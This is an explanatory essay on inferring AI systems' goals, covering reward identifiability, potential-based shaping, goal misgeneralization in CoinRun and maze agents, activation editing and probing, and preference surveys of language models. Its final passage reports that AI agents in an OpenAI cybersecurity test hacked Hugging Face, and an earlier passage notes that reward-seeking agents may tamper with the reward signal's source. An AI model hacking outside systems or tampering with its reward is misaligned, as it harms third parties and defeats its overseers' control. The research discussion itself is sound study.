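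It is also easier to accept several contents for a belief than for a goal. The frog's state can be right about a speck and wrong about an insect at the same time, but the robot must either leave the sofa or stay there. If there is no fact about which goal it has, we can't use the goal to predict whether it will leave. Its engineers would have to test it near sofas or study the mechanism that controls it. They could also add sofas, rugs and stained floors to its training. This would not rule out every rival interpretation of the goal, but it could rule out those that matter in houses.

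### When the system changes its model of the world

New rival interpretations of a goal can also appear when a system revises its beliefs about what the world contains. Suppose a harbourmaster has promised to protect all the fish in a bay, believing that whales are fish, and then learns that they aren't. Has he promised to protect the whales? He had no reason to consider this question before he learned that whales aren't fish.

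de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, discusses the same problem for artificial agents. He considers an agent whose goal is a utility function, which gives a number to each possible state in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a new model with different states, the function may no longer say how good anything is. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If its new model is based on quantum physics and doesn't mention atoms, it has to work out what its goal now requires.

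de Blanc's proposal is to translate each new state into the old model. If O₀ is the old model, O₁ the new one and U the utility function, we look for a translation φ from O₁ to O₀. The new utility function is then U ∘ φ, meaning that the agent translates a new state into old terms and looks up its value there. One new state may correspond to several old ones with different probabilities. de Blanc chooses φ, together with a translation in the other direction, so that each model predicts the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible.

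He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, a computer search matched the two new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

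The result is less obvious for other goals. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third square from the left, which in the old corridor was also the second from the right. With de Blanc's figures, the new third square gets a utility of only about 0.5 and the new fourth square gets 1, so the agent would stand in the fourth, which is second from the right. Its original goal did not favour this over standing third from the left. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

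An agent can avoid the problem if its goal concerns only its own inputs, because these stay the same whatever model it uses to explain them. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, tries to maximise the values it receives through its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because people build agents to change the world, and an agent that pursues only a signal may interfere with the signal's source.

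This means the robot's goal would survive any change in its model if the goal were to keep its sensor quiet, but might not if the goal were to keep the floor clean. Suppose the robot learns that a floor with no visible dirt can be covered in bacteria. Nothing in its training indicates whether such a floor counts as clean, so what it does next will depend on how it translates its old goal into the new model.

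## How far behaviour fixes a reward function

De Blanc's agents start with goals already written as numbers. More often, we have only a system's behaviour and want to infer its goal in that form. If we represent the goal as a reward function, we can prove how much of that function the behaviour determines. The function may differ from the one engineers used in training, because we are asking which one describes what the system is doing now.

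### From rewards to behaviour and back

A mathematical model of the robot's surroundings consists of the states they can be in, the actions open to the robot, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. We write R(s, a, s′) for the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards for successive steps, the return is their discounted total:

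G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Engineers normally choose a reward function and then look for an optimal policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, they start with the behaviour and look for a reward function that would make it optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out some early methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and found that the problem usually has many solutions. Doubling every reward leaves the same policies optimal. If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so this reward function fits any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify a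 single reward function.

### Rewards that look different but change nothing

Engineers sometimes speed up training by adding small rewards for progress, but careless additions can change what the system learns to do. In slides about this problem, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a system to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

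Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a safe way to add rewards. We give each state s a number Φ(s), which they call its potential, and change the reward for each step to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The rider now gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses by moving back. Ng and colleagues proved that this change, called potential-based shaping, never alters which policies are optimal. Unless we know more about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies is rescaling the rewards.

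Suppose a robot starts at its dock, A, and can go to a corridor, B. From the corridor it can go to the kitchen, C, where it earns 1 and the session ends, or back to the dock. No other step earns anything. Let γ be 0.9, and give the corridor a potential of 5 and the other two places a potential of 0:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
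| B to C | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |

The shaped rewards give the same returns as the original rewards on both of these routes. The route from A through B to C originally returned 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and it now returns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9. The loop from A to B and back originally returned 0, and it now returns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0. Yet someone who saw only the shaped rewards might conclude that the robot likes the corridor and dislikes the kitchen.

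The extra rewards cancel because the robot gains the corridor's potential on the way in and loses it on the way out. On a route of n steps, only the potentials of the first and last states remain:

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

As the route gets longer, the term for the last state shrinks towards zero, while the term for the first state is the same for every route from the same start. (If the session ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.) Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so even the ranking of bad policies stays the same. Moving the robot to a different environment wouldn't reveal which reward function it had, provided the discount stayed the same.

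Watching the robot learn might not reveal it either. Many systems learn by updating an estimate of the return they can expect from each action. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as a learner with the original rewards whose initial estimates include the potentials. Under many methods of choosing actions, nobody could tell the two learners apart by their behaviour. We could describe the same robot as starting out with a liking for the corridor or with high expectations of where it leads. This resembles the earlier difficulty with Priya's trip to the fridge, where changing her belief and her desire together left her behaviour the same.

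### Goals and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the agent always chooses what is best by its own reward function, but people often don't. If a smoker who has resolved to stop lights another cigarette, she may simply want the cigarette, or she may want to stop and be failing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether we can work out from behaviour both what an agent wants and how well it pursues it.

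They describe an agent by a pair (p, R). The planner, p, is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the agent's behaviour if p(R) is the policy we observe. If a rational robot with the reward function R would behave as ours does, then at least three descriptions fit:

- The robot is rational, and its reward function is R.
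- The robot is anti-rational, meaning it always chooses what is worst by its reward function, and its reward function is −R.
- The robot has a fixed habit that doesn't depend on any reward function, and every reward is zero.

Every possible reward function fits the agent's behaviour, because the planner could always be a habit that ignores the reward. Further observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume we already know what the agent would do in every state. The cleaning robot under the low sofa, for example, may be trying to keep its sensor quiet and doing it well, or trying to keep the floor clean and doing it badly.

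This matters for building a machine that gives people what they want. A policy's regret is the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible return. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function. Evidence of how people behave can't, on its own, rule out that reward function.

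### Why simplicity doesn't help

We might prefer the simplest pair that fits, as scientists prefer simpler theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length, as in the earlier example of the robot's 10,000 moves. Suppose the shortest program for the robot's policy takes 4,000 bits. Adding a short instruction to apply p to R turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for the policy, so no such pair can have a program much shorter than 4,000 bits. The program for the habit with no goal is hardly any longer than that, because it consists of the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward, so the habit is among the simplest pairs. An anti-rational robot with −R takes only slightly more bits to describe than a rational one with R, because we just have to reverse two signs.

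Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that a reasonable description of a person is more complicated than these because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes. For example, in one study the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program for their behaviour only needs to reproduce those prices, but a reasonable pair must also record how far each price was from what the goods were worth to them.

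Considering a program's running time as well as its length makes no difference. Somebody could design a programming language in which the reasonable pair was a single character, but only if they already knew which pair was reasonable.

The anti-rational description is less of a problem for a machine than it first appears. Choosing the plan that scores highest for cleanliness is the same calculation as choosing the one that scores lowest for dirtiness, apart from a change of sign. If a desire is whatever steers an agent towards an outcome, as Lewis's method of causal roles suggests, a robot that does either calculation wants a clean floor. Cases like the smoker's are harder, because her behaviour reflects both what she wants and her failure to get it.

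People nonetheless often agree about one another's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. If we assume the robot plans perfectly, we rule out the anti-rational planner and the habit, leaving the reward functions for which its policy is optimal. We could assume instead that it makes more mistakes when two actions are almost equally good. But we can't get these assumptions from behaviour alone, and a false one may mislead us. For example, if we assumed the smoker was rational, we would have to conclude that she didn't want to stop.

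Looking inside the agent might help identify its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is playing as though he has that pair, and Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. We would know which she wanted if we found out how she estimated her chance of winning and whether she matched the bet because that chance was more than half or because it was less.

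However, we would first need to know that some state in Alice's brain represented her chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise this as the symbol grounding problem. If Alice's inner symbols get their meaning from her goals, we can't use those symbols to discover her goals unless we can work out both together.

### What different evidence leaves open

Once we have made an assumption about how the agent plans, we can ask how far its behaviour narrows down the reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, calculated what several kinds of evidence would leave open if we had an unlimited amount of it:

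| Evidence | What remains open |
| --- | --- |
| An optimal policy that sometimes takes each of the best actions | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| The policy of an agent that makes more mistakes when actions are close in value | Shaping, and how the reward is divided among the possible results of an action |
| The exact return of every complete run | Shaping in which starting states have a potential of zero, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
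| Comparisons of parts of runs by judges who make more mistakes in close cases | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Comparisons of parts of runs by judges who never make mistakes | The scale of the rewards, the rewards for impossible steps, and sometimes more |

Every complete run from the robot's dock has the same return under the original and the shaped rewards, so even exact returns cannot distinguish them, but comparing single steps can. Under the original rewards, going from the dock to the corridor earns 0 and going from the corridor to the kitchen earns 1, so the second step is better. The shaped rewards reverse this ranking, since the steps earn 4.5 and −4 respectively.

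It may seem strange that judges who make mistakes provide more information than judges who don't. Skalse and colleagues use a common model in which a judge prefers the second of two runs with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the runs and β measures the judge's reliability. If β is 1, the judge prefers the better run 73 per cent of the time when the returns differ by 1, and 95 per cent of the time when they differ by 3. The rate of mistakes therefore tells us how much better one run is than the other, whereas a perfect judge tells us only which is better. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the mistakes, and real people are unlikely to follow the formula exactly.

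The remaining ambiguity doesn't matter if every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same answer to our question. Any one type of evidence in the table, except comparisons by perfect judges, is enough to find the best policy for the environment it came from. Suppose a robot knows only that somebody prefers a clean kitchen to a clean hall, and prefers either to nothing. It can't work out from this order whether to clean the hall or take a gamble that will result in either a clean kitchen or nothing.

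The ambiguity matters more if we want to use the reward function in a different environment. Suppose that when the robot drives onto a rug, it is equally likely to slide off to the left or to the right. A reward of 1 for either result has the same average as a reward of 2 for left and 0 for right, so the two reward functions lead to the same behaviour. In a house with a sloping floor, where the robot slides left nine times out of ten, the averages are 1 and 1.8. The robot might then drive onto the rug under one reward function and avoid it under the other.

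Skalse and colleagues prove that if the evidence leaves this kind of ambiguity and the new environment works differently in enough places, the reward function we infer may be almost arbitrary there. Their result applies only if rewards can depend on where a step ends, as they do in this example. They suggest collecting evidence from several environments. The cleaning robot's training also didn't determine how much reward it would get under a low sofa, since it could never reach that space.

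### Rewards as a language

If different reward functions can describe the same goal, it may be a mistake to ask what each number means. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words and grammar of a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. We can combine the rewards over time and over the possible results of each action to get each policy's expected return, then rank the policies by it. The meaning of the reward function is this ranking, which is a set of preferences over ways of behaving.

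Two reward functions with the same ranking are therefore like "Ann sold Ben the car" and "Ben bought the car from Ann". Potential-based shaping is like rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. The choice of version can still matter, because one version of a goal may be easier to pursue than another. In one of Abel and Ho's examples, people who want to eat out less may find it easier to plan if they think of the goal as cooking at home more.

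Abel and Ho also explain why we have to combine goals before working out how to pursue them. They imagine a rat whose goal is either to reach a big cheese and a small blue one, or to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. If we averaged the best routes for these two goals, the rat might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. The best route for the combined goal would take it to all three.

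According to the reward hypothesis, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines, we can think of every goal as maximising reward. If a goal is just a way of behaving, the hypothesis is trivially true. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) explains, if a policy always takes the same action in the same state, we can make it optimal by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent follows it and −1 whenever it doesn't.

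The hypothesis is harder to defend if a goal allows some policies and rules out others. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered Markov reward functions, which depend only on the current step. They said that such a function expresses a goal if every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one. They proved that there are goals of this kind that no Markov reward function can express.

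*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of an agent that has to keep going in the same direction. Suppose an owner doesn't mind whether a cleaning robot goes round a table clockwise or anticlockwise, as long as it doesn't turn back. For both directions to be optimal, moving either way must be optimal from every square. But then the robot could go back and forth between two squares without losing any reward. The engineers could avoid this by including the robot's first direction in the state, so that the reward could depend on it. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that using several reward signals instead of one also removes the limitation for almost any set of such policies.

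The 2021 paper claims that some finite environments have a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward function can express. Abel and Ho claim that every finite environment has such a set. This goes too far, because in an environment with only one state we can reward the acceptable actions.

The second result comes from Bowling and colleagues in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). As Abel and Ho summarise it, a Markov reward function can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which require, for example, that the agent can compare any two options and that its preferences don't go in a circle. The fifth requires, roughly, that delaying two outcomes by the same step shrinks the difference in value between them by the discount. So if somebody thinks two careers are too different to compare, no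 Markov reward function can represent her preferences.

### What the preferences are about

On Abel and Ho's account, two reward functions have the same meaning in an environment if they rank every policy there in the same order. In the training rooms, the floor was clean whenever the sensor was quiet, so a reward for a clean floor and an equal reward for a quiet sensor would have the same meaning. Adding a low sofa would give them different meanings without changing anything in the robot. We could avoid this by comparing them across every room the robot might enter.

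However, Bowling and colleagues' version of the theory doesn't include states of the world, only an agent that receives a stream of observations. Abel and Ho say that such an agent's wants have to show up in how it steers what it observes. If a clean floor and a disguised dirty one would always look the same to the robot, it could not prefer the clean one in this sense. But a parent who wants her child to be safe doesn't just want to see evidence that he is. A theory of what goals are about has to allow for the difference between wanting something to be true and wanting to see evidence of it, or explain why that difference isn't real.

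We could put the floor back into the model as part of its states, but we couldn't tell from the mathematics that those states represent a floor. If we swapped the labels "clean floor" and "dirty floor" everywhere in the model, the calculations would stay the same. The labels mean what they do because of the people who wrote them. Abel and Ho don't try to explain how a robot could have a goal about floors without anyone labelling its states. Similarly, a linguist can say that "Rex" refers to a certain dog and work out what sentences about Rex mean, without explaining what connects the name to the dog.

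The circularity objection applies to a preference for a clean floor just as it does to a goal, so saying that the robot's goals consist of its preferences doesn't answer it either. If we define the robot's preferences as whatever it would choose, we avoid the circularity but need an assumption about how well it chooses.

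## Experiments on what trained systems aim at

Experimenters can test assumptions about how well a trained system chooses by putting it in situations where its possible goals would lead to different actions, and by examining or changing what happens inside it. They began with agents that play simple video games and have since studied language models.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places after training, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally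 ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. We could blame the cleaning robot's parking under the sofa on a reward function that measured the sensor instead of the floor. But in CoinRun, the reward function measured exactly what the designers wanted, and the agents still did not learn to pursue it.

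This doesn't show that they wanted to reach the end of the level. An agent might have been heading for the tall wall there, or just moving right. It might even have wanted the coin but been unable to recognise it anywhere except beside the wall. To learn more, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, which separates goals that the moved coin does not:

| Possible goal | Coin in the middle of the level | End wall that the agent can pass through |
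| --- | --- | --- |
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs past the coin | Stays at the wall or comes back to it |
| Move right | Runs past the coin | Goes through the wall and keeps going |

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and went through it every time, so the wall was probably not its goal. It probably didn't expect to find the coin there either, since that would have given it a reason to stop and look. A goal of moving right fits both results, but so does a goal of getting as far as possible from the starting point. The agent might also represent neither outcome and just have a large set of habits for getting past whatever is in front of it.

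These agents have an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts reward, and the critic seemed to favour the wall. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images of the game. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In levels where the agent could pass through the wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached it, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. A question about "the agent's goal" may therefore have different answers for different parts of the agent.

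An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels, and it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than to an interest in coins.

Researchers found it fairly easy to train agents that did go to the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents ran past it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and then varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each level during training, which produced agents that went to coins anywhere in a level. Their training was also consistent with the goal of getting coins only in the last fifth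 of a level, but they did not behave as if they had that goal. What a network learns therefore depends partly on which of the goals consistent with its training is easiest to learn.

### Yellow gems and useless keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other mice with the cheese at random places in a larger region around the corner. These mice kept using the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there. Weakening the correlation between two possible goals is therefore not always enough to make a system learn the intended one.

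In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it usually chose the gem (89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the line blocked the way to the gem). The agent tended to follow colour when it had to choose between colour and shape. The training reward did not favour either object, because everything the agent had been rewarded for reaching was both yellow and a line. Before the test, anyone who wanted to know whether the agent's goal was something yellow or something line-shaped would therefore have had to examine the network itself.

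In one of these experiments, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It may have come to want keys for their own sake, or it may have wanted only open chests and wrongly expected to need every key.

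The game displayed the keys the agent had collected in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of a session trying to reach those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests. This makes the second description less convincing, because a mistake about how many keys it needed would not explain the behavior. The agent may have been attracted to anything that looked like a key, or it may have wanted real keys and mistaken the pictures for them, as a frog may mistake a pellet for a fly.

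Langosco and colleagues also tried a formal test on movements whose goal they had chosen themselves, because nobody knew in advance what these agents aimed at. On a small grid, they calculated how probable a route would be if it came from an agent heading for one of the accessible squares, and how probable it would be if it came from a fixed movement rule with no goal. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a route that led reliably to the goal's former location. The probability was 0.07 for a system that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

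So the test can distinguish a system that pursues the wrong goal from one that pursues none. However, it covers only goals of the form "reach this square" and would be impractical in a large environment. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that we can always describe a goal more specifically also applies to it.

### Editing a network's activations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of these maze networks. During its training, the cheese had always been within five squares of the top and right-hand edges. They ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged. It went to the cheese in about 71 per cent of them, so its goal was not simply to reach the corner.

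"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" used three distances in each maze to predict, with 82 per cent accuracy, whether the network would go to the cheese. The straight-line distance between the fork and the cheese mattered even after the analysis allowed for path length, as if the network were more likely to pursue cheese that looked close. The paper concluded that the network had several goals and that the situation determined which one it pursued.

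Mini and colleagues then examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes for each new input. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 16-by-16 grids. By looking at pictures of these grids, they found 11 in which high values appeared wherever the cheese was.

The network might not use a pattern like this, just as the body doesn't use the noise a heart makes. To find out, the researchers replaced the activations in the 11 grids with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The activations therefore affect the network's choices mainly by carrying information about where the cheese is, although they seem to carry some other information too.

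Mini and colleagues could even redirect the network by changing one activation out of 32,768. When they set that activation to a high value, the network often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze the activation corresponded to. This did not work for every location, and worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right-hand corner. Changing all 11 grids worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also help it find cheese.

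Like the changes to Othello-GPT's board states, these interventions show that the network uses the activations, which a correlation alone could not show. They don't settle what the activations are about. A high value might mean "the cheese is here", in which case the edit gave the network a false belief, or it might mean "go here", in which case the edit changed its aim. This network uses the cheese's position only to go to the cheese, so both descriptions predict the same movements.

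A network with more than one use for the information would make a better test. Suppose a mouse usually seeks cheese but avoids it after eating too much. If the activation means that there is cheese in a certain place, the edit should drive an overfed mouse away from that place. If the activation means "go here", the edit should still draw the mouse there. In the real network, the activation may both represent where the cheese is and direct the mouse to it.

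Such an edit also doesn't show whether the activation responds to cheese or to any patch of the same colour, because it bypasses the picture that the network normally receives. To find that out, we would need to change the contents of the maze.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found activations that concern what an agent is going to do, whereas the maze network's activations concerned where something was. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The character can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make the puzzle impossible. The agent had no built-in way to simulate the results of its moves, and Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway.

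The researchers trained probes, which are simple programs that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the character would next enter it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the character would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the agent had to wait five steps before moving. In some cases, the agent appeared to start on an obvious route and then replace it with a longer one that would work.

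The probes also gave the researchers a way to change the plan. For each possible prediction k, a probe multiplies the activations g at a square by a list of weights w_k and adds up the results to get a score:

score_k = w_k · g

The prediction is the k with the highest score. Adding w_k to g raises the score for k by w_k · w_k, which makes the network's state look more like one in which k is true. The researchers could therefore insert "the character will never step here" along a short route and an arrow at the start of a longer one.

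They did this in 200 levels where the character could take a short or a long path, and in another 200 where it could push a box by a short or a long route. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle the longer way. The success rate was 90 to 99 per cent for the character's path and 56 to 81 per cent for the box's route, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed. Random changes of similar size succeeded in about 28 to 34 per cent of the path trials and 4 to 32 per cent of the box trials, so disturbing the network at random is sometimes enough to make the agent take the longer route.

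This helps to answer a question about direction of fit. The probes alone could have found a prediction of the agent's behaviour, like the detective's list in Anscombe's example. But when Bush and colleagues changed the state, the behaviour changed to match it, so the state works at least partly like the customer's list. However, they repeated the change along the short route at every step, so the agent had little opportunity to restore its original plan, as a customer might after finding that someone had altered the list.

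The results are strong evidence that the agent doesn't only react to each position as it comes. They also distinguish its means from its end, since it still got all the boxes onto the targets after the researchers changed its route. But they don't distinguish the goal of having boxes on targets from the goal of earning the reward for putting them there, because the two outcomes occurred together. The agent also receives seven numbers for each square instead of seeing boxes, and it would play the game the same way whether its plans were about boxes or about those numbers.

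### Separating a language model's mistakes from its aims

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. They asked it to cross a grid to a goal square one move at a time. The model received the whole grid as text and, unlike the agents in CoinRun, was given its goal in the prompt.

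Larger grids and more walls made the model less accurate, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal squares, made no significant difference. So the model wasn't merely defaulting to one direction, as the CoinRun agents seem to have done. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from other texts that keys mean progress in games, and that this competed with the goal in the prompt. If they are right, we can't infer the model's goal from its instructions alone, even in a task this simple.

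They also tested whether the model's wrong moves came from mistaken beliefs. They trained a probe to read the contents of each square from the model's activations just before the model began to reason about its move. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It located the goal and the model's own position only roughly, and it was worse at finding walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the probe's map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map.

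Similar evidence about the robot under the sofa could help show whether it had made a mistake. But the evidence from the language model has two weaknesses. Some wrong moves would match the map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good. Also, in one case a simpler, linear probe identified only 39 per cent of squares while the more powerful probe identified 76 per cent, so the more powerful probe may be constructing part of the map itself.

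Arghal and colleagues also had less success with interventions than Bush and colleagues. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had worked, did not change the model's moves. They could affect its moves only by changing every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. They say they have not yet established a causal link between the maps and the behaviour. The maps might be a by-product of reading the grid, while the model chooses its moves in some other way.

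A failure can also come from a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it by

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the result we would expect if the model made full use of its abilities. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly inaccurate. The researchers estimate R_c by testing separately how well the model can determine the height of a single block. For example, if random towers average 15 cm, a model with this measuring ability should manage 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm, then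 its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

Most of the eight models Everitt and colleagues tested in early 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. The models often took too few measurements to find out which blocks were tallest, although they could estimate heights reasonably well when that was their only task. Encouraging them to try harder helped only a little. Everitt and colleagues report that the low scores were not just an effect of longer text. However, combining several small tasks may itself require an ability that their separate tests did not measure.

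The score measures how fully a model pursued the goal it was given, but not what else it may have been pursuing. A model that stops measuring early might be aiming to finish an answer quickly, or it might have no particular aim. The models in this study are much less capable than those of late 2026, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Preferences that depend on the question

These tasks all came with a goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models also have preferences that nobody gave them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which event each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question in both orders to measure how often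 a model chose each option.

From these choices they calculated a utility for each event. Their method assumes that the utility of event x varies from one occasion to another around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

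The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. These models were also fairly consistent when answering open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large models have value systems, some of them disturbing. They calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would exchange about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

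Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives from different countries with GPT-4o. On a four-point scale that made it favour one country, GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

Similar effects appeared with other questions and other models. Listing the possible answers in reverse order, or asking for an answer's number instead of its wording, changed models' answers to an opinion survey. The changes were often larger than the typical difference between people from different countries. When models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking them to explain their reasoning first could change which letter they favoured.

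Together, these studies show that large models don't answer such questions at random, but they don't show that the models would act on their answers. A person with no interest in the colour of bus tickets might still always pick blue over green and green over brown if we made her choose between pairs of colours. We could calculate utilities from these consistent choices, but she would make no effort to get a blue ticket.

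The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent either. Raters may have rewarded it for saying that all lives are equal, and Mazeika and colleagues had already observed that a model may deny a bias that appears in its choices. Khan and colleagues retested only one finding, on one model, and they don't claim that all such surveys are invalid. A better test would have a model allocate something, such as places in a simulated clinic, without asking about its values, and check whether the ranking affected its decisions.

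### Inferring a motive after the event

Outside planned experiments, investigators have also had to infer what AI agents were aiming at. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the three investigators found in six days at OpenAI studying the incident. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

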